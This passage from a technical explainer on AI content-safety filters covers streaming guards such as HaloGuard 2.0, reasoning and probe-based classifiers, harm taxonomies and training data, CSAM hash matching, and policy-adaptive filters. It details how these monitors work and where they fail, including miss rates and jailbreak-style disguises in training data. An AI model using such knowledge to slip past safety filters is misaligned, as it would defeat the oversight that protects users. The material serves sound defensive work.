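| 3 | 0.81 | Continue: above 0.70, but token 2 was not |
| 4 | 0.34 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.66 | Continue |
| 6 | 0.74 | Continue: above 0.70, but token 5 was not |
| 7 | 0.79 | Stop: tokens 6 and 7 are both above 0.70 |

A simple threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the answer at token 3, on what may have been a stray high score. If token 3 had scored 0.98, HaloGuard 2.0 would have stopped there too. Once the filter has flagged an answer, later low scores don't reverse the verdict. The multilingual version requires three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

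By the time the filter stops an answer, the user may have seen the tokens between the onset and the flag. Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of text if even a small leak would be unacceptable. Instead of ending the answer at the flag, the operator can have the main model go back and try again. The Qwen team tested a system called CARE that does this up to five times. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of answers that an AI judge considered safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens.

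### A filter that judged the request instead of the answer

A streaming filter can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. The filter handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful answer.

The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs, both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It thus gave both answers the same verdict in about 86% of pairs, which suggests that its verdict depended mainly on the request. The median first flag on the harmful answers came 40 tokens before the harm began, which supports this explanation. The developers also point out that the filter never flagged only the safe answer, but this is weaker evidence because a perfect filter wouldn't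 do so either.

The fault came from the training data. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in the main dataset, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the filter could do well in training by recognising a dangerous request and flagging any answer that followed.

#### Correcting the data

Two early attempts to fix the problem failed. In one, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. This halved the false-positive rate but reduced recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the filter began to treat whole topics as safe. In the other, they added pairs of safe and unsafe answers written by different language models. The filter's accuracy on matched pairs rose to 88%, but its average F1 on standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The developers suspect that the filter had partly learned to tell the models' writing styles apart. A good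 result on matched pairs is therefore not enough to show that a filter works well, especially when the test pairs come from the same process as the training data.

The final corrective dataset contains 106,043 answers. Each safe answer has an unsafe counterpart that responds to the same request, has a similar length and vocabulary, and comes from the same language model. For a request about arson, for example, one answer might explain how investigators trace a fire, while the other begins in the same way and then explains how to start one. Because paired answers share a request and about half of the unsafe ones open with harmless text, the filter can't rely on the request or the first few words.

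The team trained a copy of the original filter on this dataset alone. A copy trained this way in an earlier round had an average F1 of 69.1%, below the original's 72.8%. It corrected many of the original's mistakes, but its scores were bunched together, so no single threshold separated safe from unsafe answers as well as before. The team then averaged the weights of the two models, so a weight of 0.2 in the original and 0.6 in the copy became 0.4 in the released filter. Averaging kept much of the correction and spread the scores out again.

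#### What improved and what remained wrong

Average F1 on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8% for the original to 83.6% for the released filter. False positives fell from 1,465 to 912, and recall rose from 69.8% to 80.5%. The F1 score is slightly optimistic because the developers chose the stopping thresholds on the same benchmarks. When they chose thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested on the other half, F1 was 83.3%. This check does not account for the corrective data, which the team designed partly by studying the filter's errors on these six benchmarks. They screened out the test items and near-copies, but the improvement could still be smaller on unfamiliar material.

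The released filter still misses 19.5% of harmful answers across the six benchmarks and flags 14.3% of safe ones. It misses 30.1% of harmful answers on WildGuardTest, slightly more than the original did. It flags 27.0% of safe answers on Aegis 2.0, almost the same share as the original.

Averaging also makes the filter worse at detecting harm that begins midway through an answer. In the earlier round, the corrected copy detected 72.6% of these onsets and the equal average detected 47.6%, even though the average had the higher F1. An operator who mainly wants to stop harm early might prefer an average that gives the corrected copy more weight, but the developers released the equal average. They report no matched-pair result for the equal average, so it is unclear how much of the original fault remains.

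### Reasoning before the verdict

Some guard models write an explanation before the label. GuardReasoner's largest version, for example, writes about 270 tokens of reasoning per check. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) explains that this is slow because a model that writes c tokens of reasoning needs c + 1 passes, one after another, to reach its verdict, whereas a classifier attached to the hidden state needs one.

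Filters take much longer when they write out their reasoning. On the same graphics processor, the filter in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) takes 45 to 57 milliseconds with a classifier and 3.6 to 7.2 seconds with written reasoning. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), a reasoning filter takes 664 milliseconds per prompt and a comparable filter without reasoning takes 67. Shorter reasoning adds less delay. The same paper cites work by Sreedhar and colleagues in which reasoning added 170.7% to the response time, or 34.9% when the developers limited it to one sentence.

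It is less clear how much the extra time improves accuracy. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that reasoning makes its filter more accurate. But Liu and colleagues found little difference between GuardReasoner 8B and Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, which doesn't reason. GuardReasoner had an average F1 of 84.0%, while Qwen3Guard-Gen scored 82.8% in strict mode and 84.5% in loose mode, in less than a tenth of the time. The two filters were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* argues that most of the evidence is already in the text, so judging it is more like classification than working out a proof. Reasoning may be more useful when a filter has to apply an unfamiliar policy.

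A filter can save time by writing its label before its explanation, so that the operator can skip the explanation for routine traffic. ThinkGuard produces its label in about 38 milliseconds, and an optional explanation takes another 1.45 seconds. However, an explanation written after the label can't improve the label.

Another way is latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its hidden state back into the network without turning it into words. The 8-billion-parameter version of RealGuard, a filter by Liu and colleagues, does this fewer than two times per check on average. It takes 57 milliseconds per check, compared with 792 for GuardReasoner 8B, and its average F1 is slightly higher, at 84.9%. If the operator needs an explanation, a second, smaller model writes one from the hidden states in about a quarter of a second. An AI judge found up to 87.7% of these explanations acceptable, but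 that doesn't establish that they describe how the filter reached its verdict.

### Reusing the main model's activations

All these filters run a second network alongside the main model. A probe avoids most of that extra computation because it is a small classifier that takes the main model's activations as input, and the model already calculates these internal numbers as it generates text. The mathematics is almost the same as for HaloGuard 2.0's linear head, but the activations come from the model the operator is already running.

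Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe probes for Anthropic's closed models in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. During training, they average the probe's output over a sliding window of tokens, so that one unusual token doesn't make a whole answer look harmful. In the finished system, a probe screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second check, which combines a probe with a separate guard model.

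An earlier version of the system used a small guard model for the first stage. That model checked all traffic and passed only about 10% of it to the larger model, so the first stage used about 77% of the total compute. The version with probes uses one-eighth as much compute as the earlier version, and one-fortieth as much as a single large classifier running on all traffic. The version with probes flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The developers built it to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so these results don't show how well probes would detect harassment or encouragement of self-harm.

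Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar two-stage design. Its tests include long inputs and known jailbreaks that were absent from the probes' training data. Long inputs matter because a probe that works on short messages may make more errors on long documents.

Operators of open-weight models can train their own probes if they have labelled examples, but each probe, like PGuard, works with only one main model.

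### Comparing speed and memory

The next table shows measurements from Liu and colleagues, who processed inputs in batches of eight. F1 measures how well each filter detects harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-Gen is in loose mode; in strict mode its F1 is 76.5%.

| Filter | Method | Tokens written | Milliseconds per check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Label | 3 | 29 | 68.8% |
| ThinkGuard 8B | Label, then optional explanation | 7 + 433 | 38 + 1,453 | 78.8% |
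| RealGuard 8B | Latent reasoning, then labels | 15 | 57 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Label and category | 12 | 64 | 83.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | Three labels | 21 | 74 | 77.8% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written reasoning, then labels | 285 | 792 | 81.0% |

Times from different studies are hard to compare. Llama Guard 3 takes 29 milliseconds here but more than 57 in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), and *COGNIT-Guard* reports at least 200 for guard models of this kind. The gap is even larger for GuardReasoner, which takes 425 to 792 milliseconds, depending on model size, according to Liu and colleagues, but 26 to 36 in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Batch size may explain much of the gap, because a graphics processor can work on many inputs at once, which lowers the average time per input. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis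 Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) warns against comparing absolute times across studies for this reason. Its filter produces a verdict 133 times faster than the reasoning model it learned from when inputs are processed one at a time, but only 23 times faster in batches of 50.

The same issue affects the figures for streaming. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream when it checks 64 answers at once on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is each answer's share of the processor's time, but the actual delay is 23.7 milliseconds per token, because the filter processes all 64 answers together in each step. The filter checks one token while the main model writes the next, so users notice no delay unless the main model writes more than about 42 tokens per second and the filter falls behind. The developers say that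 a standard optimisation they haven't yet applied would make each step considerably faster when the filter handles a single answer.

Small classifiers need the least memory. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, the smallest version of the paper's own filter uses 1 gigabyte and takes 8 milliseconds on an H100. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 uses 1 to 2 gigabytes and takes about 9 milliseconds. GuardReasoner uses up to 78 gigabytes, nearly all of the processor's memory. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so most of those 78 gigabytes must be working memory. An operator could probably run GuardReasoner on a processor with less memory by checking fewer texts at a time.

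## Harm categories and training data

A filter learns from labelled examples which texts should get a high score. The labels depend on a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions. Two filters with the same design can therefore score the same message differently because their developers used different taxonomies.

### From a taxonomy to a label

To label a dataset, a developer gives the category definitions to annotators, who may be people or language models. An annotator compares each message, or each message together with its answer, with every definition. The annotator labels the text "safe" if it meets none of them and otherwise "unsafe", usually with the names of the categories it meets.

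The next table compares three widely used taxonomies. MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and Aegis 2.0 is a later version of NVIDIA's Aegis dataset. AIR 2024 is an academic compilation of risks named in eight government policies and 16 company policies.

| Taxonomy | Size | Some of its categories | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 12 hazards | Violent crimes, hate, defamation, specialised advice | Testing chatbots |
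| Aegis 2.0 | 12 main categories, 9 finer ones | Violence, threats, harassment, profanity | Training and testing filters |
| AIR 2024 | 314 risks in four levels | Content safety, societal, legal, and operational risks (top level) | Comparing policies |

The MLCommons list is short enough for annotators to remember, and Llama Guard 3's categories in the 2024 inventory are the same plus one on elections. AIR 2024 is much harder to use for labelling. Few annotators could apply its 314 definitions consistently, and many of the operational risks concern how an organisation runs a system, which annotators can't judge from a single message. AIR 2024 is more useful as a checklist for finding harms that a shorter list leaves out.

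Suppose a user writes, "This f\*\*\*ing laptop deleted my essay. How do I get it back?" None of the 12 MLCommons hazards covers swearing at a machine, so the label is "safe". Aegis has a category for profanity, so an annotator could label the same message "unsafe". Each label is correct under its own definitions. The Aegis label might suit a homework helper for young children, but an office assistant that blocked such messages would annoy people who needed help. A developer who merged the two kinds of data without changing the labels would teach the filter contradictory answers.

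Converting labels from one taxonomy to another is also difficult. *Shieldstral* presents two taxonomies written to differ, one with 73 detailed categories for training and another with 52 for testing. No detailed category in one exactly matches a category in the other. The training taxonomy divides sexual content by how explicit it is, whereas the test taxonomy divides it by consent, so an annotator would have to reread a text labelled "sexually explicit" to decide whether it describes an assault. This is why François and colleagues count relabelling among the costs of combining datasets.

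### Examples from people and from models

BeaverTails, which researchers at Peking University released in 2023, contains more than 330,000 human-labeled question-answer pairs. Annotators judged each pair as a whole against 14 harm categories, so a dangerous question followed by a firm refusal counts as safe. That label is correct for an output filter, but developers can't reuse it to train an input filter, which classifies the question alone and would learn to treat some dangerous questions as safe.

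Aegis 2.0 contains about 34,000 exchanges between people and language models. NVIDIA combined human annotation with a panel of language models that judged whether the responses were safe. A panel costs less than human annotators, but models with similar training may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence of a correct label than agreement among independent people.

WildGuard's dataset, from Ai2, has about 92,000 labelled examples. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and the rest came from real conversations and human writers. GPT-4 labelled the training examples, and people labelled the test set. Generating prompts let Ai2 include many jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, both of which may be scarce in ordinary chat logs.

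### Examples from written rules

Most developers collect text and then label it. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, the company Astroware AI wrote the rules first and had language models generate prompts to fit them. The rules consist of 46 policies, 29 on harmful subjects and 17 on ordinary ones such as programming and daily life. The company divided the policies into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it recorded words that appear in both harmful and legitimate requests, and the legitimate uses that a filter would be most likely to mistake for harm.

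Each harmful subcategory also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For example, one prompt might ask how to make chlorine gas, and its counterpart might ask which treaty bans the gas in war. Because the word "chlorine" appears under both labels, the filter can't classify prompts by that word alone. The developers built the harmless prompts around nine legitimate purposes, including history, law and crime detection, and required them to refer to real laws, cases or events. They checked these references and found that about 3% needed correction.

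The finished dataset has 1,259,451 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful topic | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary and harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the prompts are harmless, and they fall into two groups that reduce different kinds of false positives. Prompts close to a harmful topic train the filter to allow questions about subjects such as treaties or forensic science. Ordinary prompts make the filter less likely to flag text because of an unfamiliar format or an aggressive tone.

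Models tend to write tidier, more explicit prompts than real users do. Astroware AI therefore had its generator imitate the length and tone of existing examples, including 49,550 records from WildGuard and 30,006 from Aegis 2.0. It also added disguises such as role-play and encoded text to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the disguise alone wouldn't indicate harm. About 62% of the final prompts are translations.

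The developers kept each prompt, its counterpart and all their variants together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, they might train the filter on a harmful prompt and test it on the harmless counterpart, and it could score well by recognising the topic.

Generated labels still need checking because a model may not follow its instructions. A translation model once refused a request, answering in Swahili, and the pipeline stored the refusal as a harmless prompt because it checked only for refusals in English. The team then added a check that compares the meaning of each translation with a set of known refusals. A badly written rule would be harder to catch because every example generated from it would have the same fault, so the labels would be consistent with each other.

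### Shieldstral's yes/no questions

Mistral trained *Shieldstral* on existing datasets with conflicting taxonomies by changing what the labels meant. Each training sample contains a text, a question about it and the answer "yes" or "no". If a message contains profanity but doesn't promote violence, the answer to "Does this contain profanity?" is yes and the answer to "Does this promote violence?" is no. Both answers can be in the same dataset without contradicting each other because they answer different questions.

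The team built a converter by hand for each source dataset. It turns the original labels into questions and varies the wording of the questions so that the filter doesn't depend on one phrasing. Datasets may still give conflicting answers to broad questions such as "Is this content harmful?", so the converter also adds an instruction about how strict to be. Jailbreak data gets a strict instruction, general safety data a moderate one, and data on answer quality a lenient one. The converters produced 45.2 million text samples.

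The team also paired the same text with several questions. The table shows how this could work for a message that threatens to beat up an immigrant neighbour.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is this message unsafe? | Yes |
| Does it promote violence? | Yes |
| Does it promote violence toward immigrants? | Yes |
| Does it promote self-harm? | No |
| Does it promote violence toward children? | No |

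A filter that had learned only to recognise unpleasant text would get the last two wrong. Since any text has far more non-matching questions than matching ones, the team repeated the "yes" samples with new wording to balance the data. Each of the 45.2 million samples pairs a text with a question, so there must be fewer distinct texts.

The method depends on the original labels being complete. If annotators checked a message only for violence, the pipeline may treat it as free of hate speech. To find wrong labels, the team had an open-source language model classify the samples again, both for overall safety and for individual categories, and removed those where it disagreed with the dataset. This should catch many missing labels, but it may also remove correctly labeled samples that the model misclassified, which would leave fewer examples of the cases that are hardest for a filter.

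Public datasets seldom distinguish between closely related harms, so the team generated another 4.4 million samples. For each one, a language model received a safe text, a target category and a neighbouring category. It rewrote the text to fit the target but not the neighbour, then wrote a question about each category. For example, if the target was physical violence and the neighbour was kidnapping, the rewritten text would describe an assault without an abduction. The correct answer would be "yes" to the violence question and "no" to the kidnapping question. The same text could be reused as a "yes" sample for any broader category that contained the target.

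Training on the generated data raised F1 on an unfamiliar taxonomy from 61.1% to 84.4% but lowered it on Aegis 2.0 from 88.5% to 87.1%. Mistral recovered most of that loss by averaging the weights of models trained with and without that data, plus a small share of a general-purpose model's weights.

### When the name of a group looks like abuse

Skewed training data can cause a filter to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of harm. Suppose a training set has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are abusive. The word "gay" appears in 300 of the abusive comments and 180 of the others. Then 10% of all comments are abusive, but 62.5% of those containing the word are. A classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word as evidence of abuse, and it may then flag a harmless comment in which someone mentions being gay. Early versions of Perspective API had this fault.

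Later systems have not eliminated the problem. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate speech that used coded language, especially when it was aimed at LGBTQIA+ people, so the same groups could face both kinds of error. Error rates for open guard models may differ from those of these closed services.

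A filter can learn to treat a language as a sign of harm if its training data is unbalanced. In an early design for *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful prompts, so the filter learned to associate non-Latin scripts with danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with high confidence. The developers corrected this by translating harmless prompts too.

A similar remedy for identity terms is to add harmless texts that mention the groups to the training data. Shieldstral's questions about different groups only partly do this. They teach the filter that a threat against immigrants isn't a threat against children, but the text is still harmful. The filter also needs neutral mentions of immigrants to learn that those are safe. An operator can check whether group names alone change the filter's scores by putting different names into the same harmless sentences.

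### Child sexual abuse material

Developers can't collect and share images of child sexual abuse as they do other training data. Possessing such images is a crime in most places, and each viewing victimises the children again (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026, *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*). The amount of material is nevertheless very large. In 2025, the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 21 million reports of suspected online exploitation, along with over 61.8 million files, according to the child-safety nonprofit Thorn (2026).

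#### How hash matching works

Hash matching lets an operator detect known abuse images without holding copies of them. An authorised organisation calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each confirmed image and shares the list of hashes. The operator's software hashes every uploaded image and checks for a match in the list.

An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so anyone could avoid detection by resizing the image. Perceptual hashes stay nearly the same after small changes. PDQ, an open-source algorithm from Meta, records an image's broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Software counts the bits that differ between two hashes, and Meta suggests treating a difference of 31 or fewer as a match. A recompressed copy might differ by 10 bits, while two unrelated images would typically differ by about 128. A higher limit would catch more heavily edited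 copies but produce more false matches.

Software can normally compare two hashes only if the same algorithm produced them. *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM*, from the industry group Tech Coalition, describes a project that lets the group's members use NCMEC's hashes of known abuse videos with different, compatible hashing algorithms.

Hash matching can't detect new images, whether photographed or generated, because their hashes aren't on any list yet. Detecting them requires a classifier that analyzes the image itself, and training one requires lawful access to examples.

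#### What was missing in 2024

François and colleagues listed three datasets on child safety. One was Thorn's collection of prompts and settings known to generate abuse images, which researchers could use only with Thorn's approval. The other two contained chats with sexual predators. They also found few tools for fine-tuning or monitoring models.

Training data is easier to obtain for text filters than for image filters because developers can generate written requests for abuse material without possessing any images. *HaloGuard 1.0*, for example, includes a policy on abuse material in its strictest risk tier, with only a narrow range of uses treated as harmless. A text filter can block requests to an image generator, but it can't inspect the images the generator produces.

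#### Coop and a free classifier

In its review of 2025, ROOST reported that some of the most urgently needed open components for child safety were still unavailable. In February 2026 it released an early version of Coop, a free review system that operators run on their own computers, and in June it released a production version. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* describes a complete process in which software detects suspected material, a trained person reviews it and the system sends a report to NCMEC.

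Coop uses Meta's open hash-matching software for known images and connects to Google's Content Safety API for new ones. Only administrators and certain moderators can open the child-safety cases, according to ROOST's documentation. To reduce distress, reviewers can blur images or view them in greyscale, and videos are muted by default. Some functions are incomplete, and ROOST's roadmap includes better tools for managing hash lists, adjusting how close a match must be and recording false positives.

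In November 2026, OpenAI released an image classifier for abuse material that Coop also supports. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), approved organisations can use it free of charge if they have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. Coop provides both. But the classifier isn't open-weight. It runs through OpenAI's hosted interface, so operators can't inspect or modify it.

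Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new classifier would flag an estimated 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 200, raising precision from 20% to 38%. Reviewers would see far fewer harmless images, but the number of abusive images missed would stay about the same.

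Early users of the classifier measured different things. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children. This is the only recall figure of the three, and it covers only drawings and animations.

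OpenAI also published a model card, the first for a classifier of this kind according to ROOST. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and of some demographic groups, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. An operator could use this information to send more doubtful cases to human reviewers. Rodriguez and colleagues welcome the disclosure because platforms had relied on a handful of classifiers with little public evidence about their accuracy. Two of the five authors, François and Juliet Shen, work at ROOST, which helps OpenAI distribute the tool.

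Skewed training data leads detection tools to miss abuse, as well as to raise false alarms over identity terms. Safe Online, summarising an evaluation by a University of Bristol research centre, reports that existing tools often do worse for victims from under-represented backgrounds, largely because the training data lacks diversity. The evaluation also found no suitably diverse benchmark. In November 2026, ROOST began independent research into the accuracy of detection tools, which is meant to produce a practical guide for testing them.

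#### Permission to test

Developers of image generators also face a legal risk when they test whether a model can produce abuse images, because generating one may be an offence. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out such tests. The amendment would not by itself allow filter developers to exchange the images they need for training, so they would still depend on bodies such as NCMEC, which helped OpenAI train and evaluate its classifier.

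## Filters that apply the operator's own written policy

A policy-adaptive filter reads the operator's own rules each time it runs, so the operator can change what it flags by editing a text file. The developer of a fixed-taxonomy filter instead chooses the harm categories and trains the filter to apply them.

### Why one list doesn't suit every product

*Shieldstral* contrasts a cybersecurity research tool with a platform for mental health support. A security analyst may need to ask how ransomware spreads through an office network, and a filter that blocked the question would make the tool useless. A support service has no reason to answer that question, but it has other risks. In a group chat for people recovering from eating disorders, mentioning a calorie count could distress other members, although it would be harmless almost anywhere else.

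Some products need rules that no general list of harms would include. OpenAI gives the examples of finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and fake reviews on a review site. Other rules are narrower than the usual categories. Tech Policy Press' *AI is removing bottlenecks to effective content moderation at scale* describes a policy that covers requests to alter photographs of real people but not requests for new pictures of fictional characters. An operator with a fixed-taxonomy filter can often ignore a category or raise a threshold, but can't easily add rules like these.

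### From a written policy to a verdict

With gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-adaptive filter, the operator's software puts the policy in the system message, the part of a prompt reserved for instructions, and the content to check in the user message. OpenAI recommends a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short examples close to the boundary. An invented policy for the eating-disorder chat might read:

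> Instructions: Answer 1 if the message breaks this policy and 0 if it doesn't.
>
> Definitions: A "number" is a body weight, a clothing size or a calorie count.
>
> Breaks the policy (1): The message gives a number for anyone's body or eating.
>
> Safe (0): The message describes feelings about food without numbers. A calorie target set by a clinician is also allowed.
>
> Examples: "I'm a size 6 now" is 1. "I cried in the supermarket again" is 0.

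Suppose a member writes, "My dietitian has set me 2,200 calories a day and it feels impossible." The message contains a calorie count, but the exception for clinicians' targets applies, so the filter should return 0. A list of forbidden words that included "calories" would block the message.

Another member writes, "My dietitian has set me 2,200 calories a day and I only managed half." The exception covers the target, but other members can work out how much the writer ate, and the policy doesn't say whether that counts as a number. The operator can settle this by adding a sentence to the definition: "An amount that readers can work out counts as a number." The right answer is then 1, and the operator hasn't had to label any data or retrain the filter.

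OpenAI's guide advises operators to avoid vague words such as "usually" and to state which rule applies when two conflict. Early tests suggested that policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens, although gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable results with about 10,000. An operator can put several policies in one prompt, but each addition makes the filter slightly less accurate.

### Four filters compared

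#### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The filter writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the operator can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. It is an open-weight version of an approach OpenAI developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. OpenAI trained that tool with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its verdict under a policy matched the judgement of human experts.

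OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model receives several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right verdict under every policy.

| Model | Correct under all policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
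| GPT-5, reasoning version | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% |

These scores look low partly because the test is strict. If each item had five policies, a filter that was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score 47%. The extra training clearly helped, since the larger model scored almost 14 points higher than the version without it. The lead over GPT-5 is small and doesn't hold on every test. On ToxicChat, a public set of users' queries to a chatbot, GPT-5 had an F1 of 81.0% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b had 79.3%.

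OpenAI acknowledges that its model can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples, and that its reasoning takes a lot of time and computing power. The reasoning may also include rules that aren't in the operator's policy, so anyone who uses it to explain a decision to a user should first check that the rule is in the policy.

#### CoPE-B

CoPE-B, which the company Zentropi released in May 2026, reads a policy and a text and answers with a single token, 1 or 0. Its training follows a method that Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues developed for an earlier version, CoPE-A, and described in *CoPE* (2025). They trained CoPE-A on the same texts under different policies, with contradictory labels. One hate-speech policy might prohibit subtle slights against many groups, while another prohibits only violent threats against a few. A model that has only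 learned what hate speech looks like will get many of these examples wrong, because the label depends on the policy.

For each of seven topics, the team wrote a moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some topics, they then made small changes to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced about 15 to 25 policies per topic.

The method works only if each policy is unambiguous. To find unclear wording, the team had a language model rephrase each policy, used an automated tool to label the same texts under both wordings, and examined the texts whose labels differed. They revised each policy until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. They left out rules that depend on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true, so the results provide little evidence about policies on misinformation.

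Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* reports an average F1 of 81% for the filter on the company's own test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 and 75% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The company kept the test policies out of the training data, but its staff wrote the policies for both, which may favour its models. CoPE-B's average F1 is only one point higher than CoPE-A's. On sexual content, CoPE-B's F1 is 81%, compared with 95% for CoPE-A, and Zentropi suggests rewriting the policy to recover the loss. The company has optimised the filter only for policies in US English.

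#### Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and Shieldstral

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety accepts a custom policy alongside a prompt, an answer or an image. Its training data includes pairs of policies and verdicts from fields such as healthcare, finance and education. Singh and colleagues report an average F1 of 85% on two sets of custom policies, compared with 83% for the best competitor they tested, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3.

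The operator can have Nemotron write out its reasoning, but this doesn't always improve the verdict. Reasoning raised F1 from 72% to 83% on a policy for a game but lowered it from 86% to 73% on a policy for films. An operator would need to test Nemotron with and without reasoning on its own policy.

Shieldstral's policy is a yes/no question with a short instruction about how strict to be. According to Ponak, the operator enforces several rules by asking a separate question for each one.

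#### Cost per decision

The computing resources needed for each decision depend mainly on the filter's size and how much text it generates. CoPE-B has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, so it runs about as fast as a much smaller model. It still needs enough memory to hold all of them.

| Filter | How it applies a policy | Parameters | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
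| gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasons about the policy, then gives a verdict | 20 or 120 billion | High, because it writes out its reasoning |
| CoPE-B | Gives a verdict on the whole policy | 25.2 billion, 3.8 billion in use | One token, but needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | Gives a verdict, with optional reasoning | 4 billion | About 33 milliseconds on an H100 without reasoning |
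| Shieldstral | Answers one question per rule | 3 billion | One token per rule; runs on a consumer graphics card |

A policy-adaptive filter also has to process the policy for every message. With CoPE-B, the policy comes before the content, so a server can process the policy once and reuse the result. Shieldstral's question also comes before the content, but it changes with each rule, so the server has to process the message again for each rule. Checking a 1,000-token message against ten rules means processing more than 10,000 tokens. CoPE-B could check all ten rules in one pass, but its answer wouldn't show which rule the message broke.

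### Shieldstral's test on unfamiliar categories

Mistral tested whether Shieldstral could apply rules it hadn't seen in training by writing one fixed question for each of the 90 categories in its separate test taxonomy, including the broader levels. For each question, a language model then wrote pairs of texts, one that fits the category and one that fits a neighbouring category. The second text is also harmful, so a filter that detects only harm in general would wrongly answer yes. The language models that wrote and checked these texts were not the ones that had produced Shieldstral's training data.

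*Shieldstral* reports an F1 of 91.3% for its own filter and 94.1% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The OpenAI filter is nearly seven times as large and ran at its highest reasoning effort, so Shieldstral scores nearly as well with much less compute.

Mistral used a separate validation set to measure what each stage of training contributed. The language models that wrote this set also wrote training data, so it is a less demanding test.

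| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on public datasets | 90.8% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| With generated examples added | 75.9% | 95.0% | 84.4% |
| After averaging several models' weights | 92.0% | 85.7% | 88.7% |

With public data alone, the filter missed more than half of the matching texts. Adding the generated examples fixed this problem but made the filter flag many texts from neighbouring categories. Averaging the weights then raised precision to slightly above its level with public data alone, while recall stayed much higher.

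The F1 scores in the middle rows are less impressive than they look. The untrained model answered "no" every time and was right in 37.8% of cases, so the correct answer was "yes" in about 62%. A filter that always answered "yes" would therefore have an F1 of about 77%. The version trained on public data scored below that, and the next version scored only about seven points above it. The final version's high precision is better evidence that it can tell similar categories apart.

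Most of the subjects weren't new to the filter either, since ten of the 12 broadest test categories have a rough counterpart in the training taxonomy. The test shows that Shieldstral can apply new boundaries within familiar kinds of harm, but not whether it could apply an unusual rule like the ban on calorie counts, or a policy that allows something it was trained to treat as harmful.

### Following the policy or following habit

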